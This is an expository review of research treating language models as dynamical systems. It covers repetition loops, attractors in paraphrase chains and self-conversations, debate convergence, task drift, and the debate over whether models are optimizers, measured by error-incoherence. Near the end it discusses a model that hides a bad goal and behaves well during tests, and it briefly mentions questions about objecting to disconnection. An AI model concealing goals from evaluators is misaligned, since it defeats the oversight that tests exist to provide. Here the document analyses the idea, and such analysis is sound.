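Planning doesn't seem to require a recurrent network. Bush and colleagues and the 2024 team both report evidence of plans in a Sokoban player with no recurrence, and Arghal and colleagues decoded a language model's planned moves on a grid. But Sussillo and Barak's method needs one rule F applied repeatedly. Language models are transformers, which pass their input through a stack of different layers, so a state that one layer leaves unchanged may change in the next.

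Mathematicians get around this by studying a simplified transformer with the same weights in every layer. Each token is a point on a sphere, and attention, the operation that lets tokens influence one another, pulls it toward the others, most strongly toward similar ones. Borjan Geshkovski and colleagues (2023) proved that the tokens cluster under various conditions. In one simple case, tokens that start in the same hemisphere all converge on a single point. For two tokens at an angle φ, the equation is

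dφ/dt = −2 sin φ / (1 + e^(β(1 − cos φ)))

where β is how strongly attention favors similar tokens. At β = 0 this is −sin φ, the equation for wagging fingers with b = 0, and the tokens fall into line as the fingers do.

The theorem describes the limit of infinite depth, which can be a poor guide to a real model. If one layer counts as one unit of time and the tokens start 90° apart, then at β = 0 they are within a degree of each other after five layers, but at β = 10 they have moved only about half a degree closer after 100. The simplified model also leaves out the other half of each layer, which processes every token separately. Farid measured Pythia language models and found that training makes each layer stretch small differences more, which works against clustering. Complete clustering would be a failure, because the tokens would become indistinguishable.

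Another proposal is that the layers carry out an optimization. Language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, and some researchers have constructed weights with which each layer performs one step of gradient descent on those examples. Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe (2025), in *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments*, doubt that trained models work this way, because real weights don't meet the construction's assumptions, the models' outputs don't match those of gradient descent, and hard tasks could take millions of steps, far more than a model has layers. They suggest that models may instead retrieve similar examples, much as an associative memory does. In classic models of associative memory, the network retrieves a memory by settling into an attractor.

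Even if the layers perform gradient descent, reducing the error on some examples falls far short of pursuing an outcome in the world, a point also made in the 2025 Sokoban study. The limit on depth matters less for a model that writes out its reasoning, because the text passes through all the layers again for each new token.

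## Attractors in conversations and agent loops

A language model generates each token from the text it has already written, so patterns in its output can reinforce themselves. The same thing happens when two models exchange messages, or in an agent loop, where a program repeatedly feeds a model its own last output. In all of these settings, researchers have reported attractors of the recent text or of some summary of it, such as its tone.

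Nudging a system can show whether an attractor is stable, but not whether it is a goal. To test for a goal, we can block the system's usual route to the outcome and see whether it finds another. Almost nobody has deliberately done this with generated text, but a few experiments come close.

### Repeating the same words

In the simplest case, a model gets stuck repeating the same output. In an essay that applies ideas from physics to model text, Jan K had OpenAI's small model ada simulate coin flips by allowing it only the tokens 0 and 1. Once the model had produced the same digit four or five times in a row, it was very likely to keep producing it.

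Farid worked out how hard it is to leave such a loop. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. Before sampling, the program divides the logits by a number called the temperature, T, so a low temperature favors the top token and a high one makes the choice more random. If the repeated token leads its best competitor by g, the chance of breaking out at any one step is roughly

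e^(−g/T)

which is also the formula for how often a jiggling particle escapes from a well of depth g. With g = 6, the model breaks out about once in 400 tokens at T = 1, but only once in 160,000 at T = 0.5. The temperature that gives one expected escape in N tokens is g/ln N, or 1.30 for 100 tokens and 0.65 for 10,000. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, Farid found that the lead g grows as the loop goes on and then levels off. Larger models needed a higher temperature to get out.

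Farid also tried three ways of breaking loops in GPT-2: raising the temperature when a loop starts, deleting the text back to where the loop began, and adjusting the temperature continuously. All three removed exact loops, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature. Farid suggests this is because the text the model has already written traps it, while these methods mostly change the randomness of sampling.

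These loops mostly disappeared after such an interruption, whereas a model whose goal was to repeat the sentence should return to it. Loops can even interfere with a goal. When Farid gave the small reasoning model Qwen3-0.6B school math problems at a temperature below 0.6, it rethought the same step until it ran out of tokens.

### Rewriting a text over and over

A program can also ask a model to paraphrase a passage repeatedly, each time starting from the previous result. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the model settles into alternating between two versions, and attributed this to the way next-token prediction reinforces itself. The instruction probably contributes too, because a paraphrase has to differ from its source, so a single text can't be a fixed point and the shortest possible cycle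 has two texts.

In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) compared two instructions on the same model. Tacheny converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. When the model repeatedly paraphrased a text, successive versions grew more similar and stayed in one cluster. Similarity kept fluctuating when the instruction was to negate the text, and no lasting cluster formed.

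Tacheny saw no cycles between clusters, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the result of Wang and colleagues, because the two studies used different measurements. Two wordings of the same passage have nearly the same embedding, so Tacheny's method would classify a cycle between them as a fixed point.

The goal in the prompt is enough to explain both results. The same weights converged under one instruction and wandered under another, so the claim that a model has an attractor is incomplete unless it specifies the prompt.

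### From repetition to chaos

Sampling makes ordinary text generation random and its states discrete, which rules out most of the mathematics of smooth dynamical systems. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, avoids both problems by skipping the sampling. The model computes its probabilities for the next token, and the program feeds back the probability-weighted average of all the token embeddings:

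F(x) = Eᵀ softmax(z(x)/T)

Here x is the embedding just fed to the model, z(x) is the model's logits, softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and E is the table of token embeddings. The prompt never changes and the model receives only one fed-back embedding at a time, so F is a fixed rule from states to states.

Jones also steered the model by adding a constant vector to its internal activations. To make the vector, Jones averaged the activations for eight sentences on philosophical themes such as consciousness, and subtracted the average for eight mundane ones. Jones then varied temperature and steering strength. On one 512 × 512 grid of these settings for a small Qwen model, the loop settled into repeating text in about 66% of cases and was chaotic in 30%. One of the repeating texts alternates between "is" and "it". Both regimes appeared in models from three families, with sizes from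 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

The derivative of F explains the chaos. It is the product of the network's sensitivity to its input and a factor for how closely the next tokens compete. For two tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p, the second factor is proportional to p(1 − p)/T. At T = 0.2, p(1 − p)/T is 1.25 if the two are tied but only 0.03 if one leads by a single logit. Small differences therefore grow mostly when tokens are nearly tied. If we remove the network and feed x directly into the competition between tokens, the loop lowers an energy function at every step, so it can't cycle.

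This analysis makes testable predictions. After a repeating loop vanishes at a bifurcation, the system still lingers near where the loop was. Jones calculated the length of these delays in advance from the model's derivatives, and 42 of 48 forecasts were right to within one turn of the loop. Jones also proved that two attractors coexist at one setting, a two-step loop and a three-step loop, so the starting point determines which one the model ends up in.

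When Jones changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which alters rounding errors, the text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops and in 7 of 192 repeating ones.

A utility function doesn't seem to add anything here, because the loop isn't directed at any outcome. But Jones points out that ordinary generation, with sampling and a growing text, is a different system, so the forecasts don't apply to chatbots.

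### Two copies of one model in conversation

In 2025, Anthropic reported that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, they kept ending up in what it called a "spiritual bliss" attractor. In more than 90% of conversations, as Ko and Geiping describe it, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols and very few words. The writer Scott Alexander suggested that each copy repeats its partner's slight bias a little more strongly, so the bias compounds.

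In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) repeated the experiment with seven other models. Each model held five conversations of 60 messages with a copy of itself. The prompt told both copies that they were AI agents with complete freedom to explore any topic, and the first message was "Hello!". Claude Sonnet 4.5 then assigned each transcript to one of six phases, the last two of which counted as spiritual bliss.

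Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached those phases within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly remained in the earlier phases. So the state isn't peculiar to Anthropic's models, and not all of Anthropic's models settle into it. A long goodbye can be misclassified as the last phase, since both consist of short, repetitive messages. Lopez-Sola and colleagues therefore counted the last phase only if the conversation had been in one of the later phases for some time before the identical closing messages began.

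They also varied the setup for DeepSeek. All five conversations with the standard setup reached the bliss phases, but none of the five with a changed setup did. In two of those, the model played a tax accountant, who was crooked in one conversation. The other three kept the standard prompt but replaced "Hello!" with an arithmetic problem.

Those three conversations are the closest thing to a blocked route in this literature. The prompt still gave both copies complete freedom, so a model with the goal of reaching a spiritual exchange had nearly 60 messages in which to change the subject, but none of the conversations became spiritual. Three conversations with one model aren't much evidence, and the copies may have taken the arithmetic as a request to stick to arithmetic. Still, we would expect this result from an attractor with a limited basin, and not from a goal that the model pursues by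 whatever means it has.

Three of the seven models that Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested did not enter the attractor, and a different first message kept a fourth from entering it. These results count against their suggestion that the attractor reflects the dynamics of dialogue itself and not a particular model or prompt.

A better test would pair the model with a scripted partner that keeps returning to a dull practical topic. If the model drifts toward bliss only when its partner goes along, compounding is a good explanation. If it keeps trying different ways to steer the conversation back to bliss, there would be some reason to call bliss a goal.

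The state a conversation reaches can also affect what a model does afterward. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 42 questions of a survey about its worldview when it had no conversation in its context, but declined all 42 when its context contained its own 60-message dialogue.

### When different models meet

Ko and Geiping's own experiments used debates instead of free conversation. Two models argued for 20 turns about one of 20 topics, such as zoos or the death penalty, one assigned to support the proposal and the other to oppose it. In self-play, both sides were copies of the same model. The researchers turned each message into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the topic's average, so that the remaining differences were mostly in style and position.

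In self-play, the debates started close together and then separated by model. Repeated runs ended in similar regions, which Ko and Geiping call attractor-like basins. The separation persisted when they stopped assigning sides.

Their main measure of separation is weaker than it looks. For each model, they divide the average squared distance between its endings and those of the nearest other model by the spread of its own endings. They count any score above 1 as separation, and the eight models score from 1.50 to 4.08. But the average squared distance always equals the model's own spread plus the average squared distance of the other model's endings from the center of its own. The score therefore can't be below 1. Two models with identical endings would each score 2, and four of the eight models score lower than that.

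Another of their measures runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when endings lie closer to other endings from the same model than to endings from different models. The result was 0.07, which is small but statistically clear. So the models have recognizable end regions, but these overlap a lot.

The trajectories also don't contract as the word "attractor" suggests. If a model's debates on all topics approached one region, their spread should shrink. Between the first and last turns, the spread shrank for three models and grew for the other five. It more than doubled for Claude Opus 4.5, which debated for only 10 turns.

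The more interesting results come from mixed pairs. Let s_A and s_B be where models A and B end up in self-play on some topic, and m_A where A ends up when it debates B. The pull on A is

α = (m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

which is 0 if A ends where it would have anyway and 1 if it moves all the way over to B's side. The average pull was 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano and only 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5. In the debates between Haiku and GPT-4o mini, the pull on GPT-4o mini was larger by 0.51. On average, the two models in a mixed debate ended 24% closer together than they did in self-play. The figure was 68% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came no closer at all.

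The formula overstates the pull somewhat, because it measures both A's movement and the direction to B from the same self-play ending. If that ending was unusual, a more typical ending in the mixed debate will look like movement toward B even if B had no influence. This affects models whose endings vary a lot, like GPT-4.1 nano, the most. Haiku's endings also vary a good deal, but it still has the lowest score, so it probably does resist the pull.

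A separate language model scored the messages for traits, and these scores help interpret the geometry. Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models, and its partners started doing the same. Nearly all the models also became friendlier. Between the first and last few turns, agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.69 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The nearest thing to a goal in this experiment is the side each debater was assigned, and debaters' positions did not change in step with their style. Some GPT debaters assigned to oppose a proposal became more supportive of it, while Grok held an extreme position throughout, even when its messages came to resemble its partner's. Without assigned sides, each model settled at its own level of support and didn't become steadily more extreme, which is also evidence against the idea that self-conversation amplifies every bias. A conversation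 can therefore reach an attractor in style whether the models keep an aim, drift away from it or have none.

### Drift away from a role or a task

A conversation can also move a model away from the behavior its developers want. Christina Lu and colleagues (2026) found a direction in models' activations, which they call the assistant axis, that tracks how closely a model's behavior matches its usual helpful persona. Ko and Geiping report that models drift along this axis in long conversations, particularly when discussing their own nature or talking to vulnerable users. If the persona were a strong attractor in those conversations, a model that left it would tend to return. The drift suggests that the basin of attraction is shallow there, or that the conversation keeps pushing the model out of it.

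The same worry applies to tasks, since an agent might gradually lose track of what it is supposed to do. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift levels off at an equilibrium. They compare a model with a reference, GPT-4.1, that reads the same conversation. At each turn t, they compute

D_t = Σ_y q_t(y) log( q_t(y) / p_t(y) )

where q_t(y) is the probability that the tested model gives to token y and p_t(y) is the reference's. D is zero if the two agree completely.

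In one experiment, language models played customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, and dealt with a shop's or an airline's AI agent. D stayed within a fairly narrow band. Reminding the models of their goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average D by 6% to 12% and raised another model's rating of how well they kept to the goal from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. But this correction came from the experimenters. A system steering toward its goal would detect and correct its own drift, and a leveling-off of D doesn't show that the models did this. D also combines drift with differences in style, because a model that pursues the right goal in different words from GPT-4.1 will have a high D from the first turn.

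The stronger claim is that a restoring force pulls the models back. Dongre and colleagues tested it on an eight-turn writing task. The model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points of limited length, while new instructions asked for a chattier style or a personal anecdote. They fitted the change in D from each turn to the next by a straight line,

D_{t+1} − D_t = a + bD_t

and took a negative slope b, together with a correlation below −0.7 between D and its next change, as signs of a restoring force.

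Pure noise passes this test. If someone rolls a six with a die, the next roll can't be higher and will probably be lower, though nothing pulls the die back toward 3.5. Suppose D just scatters around a fixed level, independently at each turn, with variance σ². Then the covariance between D_t and the next change is −σ², and the change has variance 2σ², so the correlation is

−σ² / (σ × √2σ) = −1/√2 ≈ −0.71

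and the slope is −1. For the rank correlation that Dongre and colleagues used, the figure is about −0.69 if the noise is normally distributed.

| Model | Reminders | Correlation | Slope b | Variance explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.32 | −0.96 | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −0.89 | −1.25 | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | −0.75 | −1.05 | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | −0.54 | −1.01 | 28% |
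| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −0.89 | −1.43 | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | −0.82 | −2.44 | 54% |
| Independent noise (expected) | – | −0.7 | −1 | 50% |

Two of the six correlations are not below −0.7, although Dongre and colleagues say all six are. Half the slopes are within 5% of −1, so D at one turn barely predicts D at the next. Eight turns give only seven changes, and each of the six correlations is a value that seven pairs of numbers can produce, so each was probably calculated from seven data points and would vary widely by chance.

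With the last Llama slope, b = −2.44, the equilibrium would be unstable, because a deviation of 1 becomes −1.44 at the next turn, then 2.1, then −3.0. The estimate is too uncertain to take literally, but it can't count as evidence for a stable equilibrium. The reminders also raised the 70B model's estimated equilibrium slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7.

A real restoring force that worked gradually would give a weaker correlation than noise does. If each turn removed 30% of the deviation, the slope would be −0.3 and the correlation about −0.39. To find such a force, an experimenter could push D far from its usual level once and watch whether it returns over several turns. The existing data show that D didn't run away over eight turns, but not that a restoring force prevented it.

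### A potential function for an agent loop

Song and colleagues make the boldest claim about agent loops, that a model's outputs tend to move toward lower values of a potential function. In one of their tasks, the model sees a word whose letters add up to 100, counting A as 1 through Z as 26, and has to produce another such word, which becomes its next prompt.

This task has a clear attractor. The researchers started 100 chains of ten steps from different strings, including nonsense such as ZZXX. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the word ATTITUDE in 99 of them, usually in one step, and then tended to alternate between ATTITUDE and DISCIPLINE. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached ATTITUDE in 89 chains.

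The attractor works against the assigned task here, because the rules don't allow Claude to repeat its habitual answer, ATTITUDE. In 3,542 attempts from that word, Claude found another valid word only 62 times. In the other 98%, it repeated the prompt or gave an invalid answer, even though it had produced PERSONAL and PROBLEM on other occasions.

A potential can be calculated from the same counts. Claude went from ATTITUDE to PERSONAL in 31 of 3,542 attempts, and from PERSONAL to ATTITUDE in all 3,500. The second probability is 114 times the first, and the natural logarithm of 114 is 4.7, so the potential of PERSONAL is 4.7 higher than that of ATTITUDE. Under detailed balance, giving each state a single potential value reproduces these ratios for every pair of states.

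For the main test, Song and colleagues used an agent that proposes formulas to fit a data set, with several language models taking turns. They recorded 50,228 transitions among 7,484 formulas. The test then had three steps:

1. Find the heights V that minimize the sum of P(g|f) × e^(−(V(f) − V(g))/2) over all observed moves from a formula f to a formula g. Moves uphill add the most to this sum.
2. For each pair of formulas with moves in both directions, compute the logarithm of the forward probability divided by the backward one.
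3. Compare this with V(f) − V(g).

The correlation was 0.92. Song and colleagues used the same transitions for fitting and comparison, so some of that could come from the fit. They checked this by redirecting each formula's moves to random targets and refitting, which gave a correlation of 0.00. Simulated data that obeyed detailed balance exactly gave 0.97. Reusing the data therefore explains little of the result, though the correlation drops to 0.82 for the pairs with the most data.

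A more serious problem is that the comparison covers only about 1,300 pairs. It leaves out 18,935 others, about 93% of the total, because the researchers saw moves in only one direction. A loop that runs mostly one way would violate detailed balance, and it would produce pairs of this kind. Most of the excluded pairs rest on a single observed move, so they may just reflect too little data. Song and colleagues show that these pairs are roughly compatible with the fitted heights, but this is a much looser test.

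The random-target check doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. The models may draw each formula from a fixed distribution π, regardless of the current formula. The ratio of forward to backward moves between f and g would then be π(g)/π(f), and V = −log π would satisfy detailed balance exactly. Claude's word chains look a lot like this, since nearly every word leads to ATTITUDE. The check can't detect this because choosing targets uniformly at random also removes the models' bias toward certain formulas. A better check would shuffle the targets while preserving the number of times each formula appears as one.

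The result also applies to the models' proposals, not the whole agent. The program normally shows the models the best formulas so far, but for this study Song and colleagues set it to choose among earlier formulas almost at random so that they could sample the whole state space.

The agent's assigned task is to find formulas that fit the data, so if V were its goal, formulas with a lower V should fit better. Song and colleagues found that the models tend to move to formulas with a low potential even when these don't fit the data better. In an explicit version of V based on features such as a formula's complexity, 70% of the common moves lowered the potential and 26% raised it. The potential describes which formulas the models are inclined to write, and the program needs a separate step to find out which of them fit the data well.

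## The argument that language models are dynamical systems and not optimizers

Studies of conversations and agent loops describe language models as dynamical systems because the vocabulary is convenient. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that a language model is a dynamical system to begin with, and becomes an optimizer only if training makes it one. They think this affects how advanced AI will fail, because an optimizer with the wrong objective would fail the same way every time, while a system that doesn't reliably optimize anything would fail differently on each attempt.

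The paper's title comes from an earlier essay by one of its authors. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suspected that smarter agents behave less coherently, and tested this with a pilot survey covering 60 animals, people, organizations and machine learning models. Five scientists ranked them by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how well a single fixed utility function could explain their behavior. Within each category, the smarter entities tended to rank lower on coherence. But the raters disagreed widely about coherence, and they may have ranked smarter entities lower because their goals are harder to work out.

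### From trajectories to failures

The argument in the 2026 paper runs roughly as follows.

1. A language model that writes text or takes actions traces a trajectory through a state space with a great many dimensions.
2. Among all dynamical systems, those that optimize a fixed loss have measure zero, which means that they take up none of the volume, as a line takes up none of the area of a page.
3. So a model will act as an optimizer only if developers train it to, and this gets harder as its range of states and actions grows.
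4. Random deviations add up along a trajectory unless something corrects them.
5. So when very capable models fail at long tasks, they will mostly fail inconsistently.

Language models are dynamical systems, but this doesn't show that they aren't optimizers, because every optimizer is also a dynamical system. For example, Flint's program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent is both. In a revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues use the more careful phrase "natively dynamical systems, not optimizers", and their paper applies the description to language models before reinforcement learning. The frontier models they tested had already gone through reinforcement learning.

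Whether optimizers have measure zero depends on how strictly we define them. Take linear systems with two variables:

dx/dt = ax + by, dy/dt = cx + ky

Such a system follows the steepest slope of a fixed loss only if b and c are equal. If we drew the four numbers at random, this would never happen, so the second step is correct for exact steepest descent. With n variables, n(n − 1)/2 pairs of numbers have to match, which is 499,500 pairs for 1,000 variables.

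An optimizer in the looser sense only has to move reliably toward better values. The inward spiral from the discussion of Lyapunov functions has b = 5 and c = −5, but x² + y² still falls at every moment, and would do so if we changed all four numbers slightly. If we draw the numbers from a standard normal distribution, about 15% of the resulting systems lower x² + y² from every starting point, and 25% lower some fixed quadratic loss. So these approximate optimizers don't have measure zero, but they become rare as we add variables. With three variables, the 15% drops to about 2.5%.

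The rarity of optimizers among dynamical systems would matter if training picked systems at random, but it picks them for their performance. RobertM makes this objection in the blog post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, quoting an answer from Claude Opus 4.5. Systems that can write grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, yet language models do both. One of the paper's authors accepted this and replied that developers have to work hard for every useful property.

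With that concession, the argument no longer predicts much. A model needs training both to pursue any objective reliably and to pursue the intended one. The third and fifth steps depend on which of these it learns first, and we can't infer that from the volume of each set.

The fourth step is better supported. Suppose each action adds an independent random deviation with variance 1. After 1,000 actions, the variance of the accumulated deviation is 1,000. If the agent corrects 10% of its accumulated deviation with each action, the variance levels off at 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3. So even weak correction greatly reduces the variance on a long task, though how much real agents correct is an empirical question.

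### Error-incoherence

Hägele and colleagues measure inconsistency by giving a model the same task many times and splitting its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the target, and variance is how much individual results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance across all tasks divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 if all its error comes from variance.

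The coding tasks are the simplest example. A test program checks the model's code and returns 1 if the code passes and 0 if it doesn't, so the target is 1. Suppose two models each make 30 attempts at a task that has one test.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passes | 27 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Error | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Bias² | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Variance | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.9 | 0.1 |

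The two models are equally variable, but A scores much higher because it has less bias. For a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. For a task with several tests, if we pick one of the model's failures at random, error-incoherence is the chance that a new attempt would pass that same test.

This is useful because it indicates how often retrying will help. But it isn't what most people mean by incoherence, since A is clearly the more dependable model.

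### Longer reasoning and larger models

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The tasks were difficult science questions from a test called GPQA, general knowledge questions from MMLU, software repairs from SWE-bench, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would object to being disconnected. Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they ran each question three times with each of ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt.

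They then sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned or how many actions they took. In nearly all cases, errors varied more on the questions with longer reasoning. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every attempt.

Models may reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the whole pattern. To check this, the researchers split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The two halves had similar accuracy, but the half with more reasoning had much higher error-incoherence.

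This rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but not every other explanation. On some questions, a short argument may lead to only one or two plausible answers, while a long argument could end at any of the four. The answers from longer attempts would then vary more even if reasoning did not make the model less stable.

A better test is to change the length of the reasoning deliberately. When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. So attempts that happen to run long are more variable, but making a model reason for longer doesn't generally make it more variable. An attempt may run long because something has gone wrong, as when a model keeps discarding its own conclusions.

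Task difficulty doesn't explain the rise in error-incoherence on SWE-bench, though some critics think the rise is trivial because harder tasks naturally produce more random mistakes. If every test in a coding task becomes harder, the pass rates drop and error-incoherence drops with them. The rise may instead occur because the benchmark includes tests that passed before the agent changed the code, and a long run has more chances to break one of them.

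On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models made less variable errors. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence (the share of error due to variance) stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. This share can rise even as bias² and variance both fall, if bias² falls faster. Suppose both start at 0.5, and each tenfold increase in size divides bias² by 4 and variance by 2. After two such increases, the total error falls from 1 to about 0.16, while the share due to variance rises from 50% to 80%.

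RobertM argues that the paper's abstract overstates this with its claim that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". In Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of MMLU questions and rose only slightly in the hardest. Meta's Llama 3 models also did not follow the upward trend on the hardest MMLU questions. The revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues fairly describes the relationship between size and incoherence as inconsistent.

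Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, went back to the raw data and found that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend. These results are compatible. A larger model can be more consistent overall and still have a higher share of variance in the errors it has left. (Larger models' stated preferences also fit a utility function better, which is a different kind of coherence again.)

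Averaging several attempts reliably reduces variance. In an experiment with 320 samples from o4-mini for each GPQA question, averaging the probabilities from groups of E attempts reduced variance in proportion to 1/E and left bias unchanged. If an error is half bias and half variance, averaging 32 attempts cuts error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, from 50% to about 3%. Averaging can't correct an action that an agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

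### A transformer that imitates steepest descent

To find out whether a model learns the right objective before it learns to pursue it reliably, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to copy an optimizer. The loss was a bowl in four dimensions,

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

where b is the lowest point and A makes the bowl 50 times as steep in some directions as in others. A conventional program started from 20,000 random points and took 4,096 steps of length 0.005 from each, always in the direction of steepest descent. The transformers, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, learned to predict each step from the current position, written out as digits and signs. In the test, each transformer made 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, and its own output determined where it went next.

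Larger transformers followed the correct path for longer, while small ones left it at some point and got stuck away from the minimum. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the models learned the correct objective before they learned to maintain long sequences of steps.

Bias and variance don't measure the same thing here as in the other experiments, however. The transformers always output the most probable digit, so they took the same path every time from a given starting point. The variance is between runs from different starting points, and a systematic mistake can produce it. Suppose a transformer always stops 0.1 short of the minimum, whichever side it comes from. If the starting points are spread evenly around the minimum, the endpoints average to the minimum itself, so the bias is zero and all the error counts as variance.

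Even the program that the transformers copied would probably score high on error-incoherence. Its steps never shrink, so it keeps jumping around the minimum, which produces scatter with little bias. A transformer that copied the program perfectly would do the same. Some of the rise in error-incoherence may therefore occur just because the larger transformers copy the program better.

RobertM also objects that the small transformers have a high bias because they lack ability, not because they prefer some other minimum. The paper's main argument, though, treats bias as the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. A fall in bias that comes from greater skill is therefore weak evidence about the goals of much more capable systems.

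The experiment is more useful as a counterexample to a sharp division between dynamical systems and optimizers. Each transformer applies a fixed rule to get from one position to the next, so it is strictly a dynamical system, and the largest ones are also good approximate optimizers. Researchers could use Sussillo and Barak's method to check whether the small transformers that stagnate have an attractor in the wrong place.

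### What a high score leaves open

RobertM points out that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost totally incoherent, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as coherent. In reply, one of the paper's authors agreed that the word "incoherence" caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". The author also accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence.

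RobertM also complains that the paper assumes away models that hide a bad goal and behave well during tests. One author replied that such a model would consistently produce an unwanted outcome, so its failures would count as bias. That is true if the test catches those failures. But if the hidden goal never affects the model's behavior during tests, it adds nothing to the measured error, and any unintentional mistakes could give the model a score near 1.

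The score also combines failures with different causes. An agent might lose track of an instruction over a long task, never look up a fact it needs, or have all the information and weigh it badly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports the first of these. When the software shortened the agents' earlier text to save space, they could no longer use some of their instructions effectively. An experimenter could separate the causes by repeating the lost instruction just before the decision and checking whether the failures stop.

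Graham and colleagues add two causes that don't involve failure: the question may be ambiguous, or the model may have no preference between the answers. They wrote 175 short, clear questions for which neither was likely, asked each model every question 20 times, and had another model sort the answers into incompatible positions. Frontier models averaged about 1.06 effective positions per question, and each gave a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions.

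Models fine-tuned on narrow data were much less consistent. When asked 20 times who it was, a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 took the same position every time. Mixing ordinary data into the training of another set of models restored their consistency, though only in a small number of trials. So a model's consistency depends heavily on its training data, which the argument from the volume of all dynamical systems leaves out.

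The questions are short, and Graham and colleagues designed their method to detect only glaring contradictions, so their results don't conflict with the finding that errors vary on long tasks.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Bias is defined only relative to a known target, so they chose tasks with correct answers, unit tests or a fixed loss, and can say little about open-ended or hidden goals. They did not investigate what causes the variance. They also believe their tasks had no serious flaws in the training objective. They expect that where developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias will dominate as models improve, because better training reduces the other errors but not this one.

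Variance also doesn't rule out a utility function. The formula for MEG describes an agent that pursues U, with β setting how reliably it picks the best option. At a moderate β, such an agent makes scattered errors when the best options have similar utility. High error-incoherence is therefore evidence that a model isn't consistently pursuing the wrong outcome, but the model could still be an unreliable optimizer of the intended one.

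### Newer models and longer tasks

The original experiments date from the summer of 2025. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted 165 research and file-handling tasks and 26 customer service tasks five times. For a task with success rate p, their consistency score is

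(2p − 1)²

which is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Models A and B from the earlier example would both score 0.64, so this measure doesn't penalize the better one.

Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. This finding supports the claim that scale doesn't reliably remove variance, and it doesn't share the peculiarities of error-incoherence.

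Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five agents on 108 long professional tasks, five times each. Each run was graded pass, partial or fail. Depending on the agent, between 18% and 46% of the tasks received different grades across the five runs.

There is also some evidence that deviations build up over a run. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared successful and failed runs of the same agents and found that failed runs gradually drifted away from the sequence of tools that successful runs shared. The pattern held for 11 model families. However, agents failed some tasks every time because they consistently took a wrong path.

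Two other studies report that errors are mostly systematic. *MortarBench* (2026) gave models two versions of the same mortgage questions, each with different documents. When a model got the first version wrong, it was 3 to 10.7 times as likely to get the second wrong, depending on the model (6.8 times for GPT-5.5). The study attributes most of the errors to consistent false beliefs.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because differences in difficulty between questions would have the same effect. Suppose a model gets a tenth of the questions wrong half the time, at random, and the rest wrong 1% of the time. It is then about 12 times as likely to get the second version of a question wrong after an error on the first as after a correct answer, even though it has no false beliefs.

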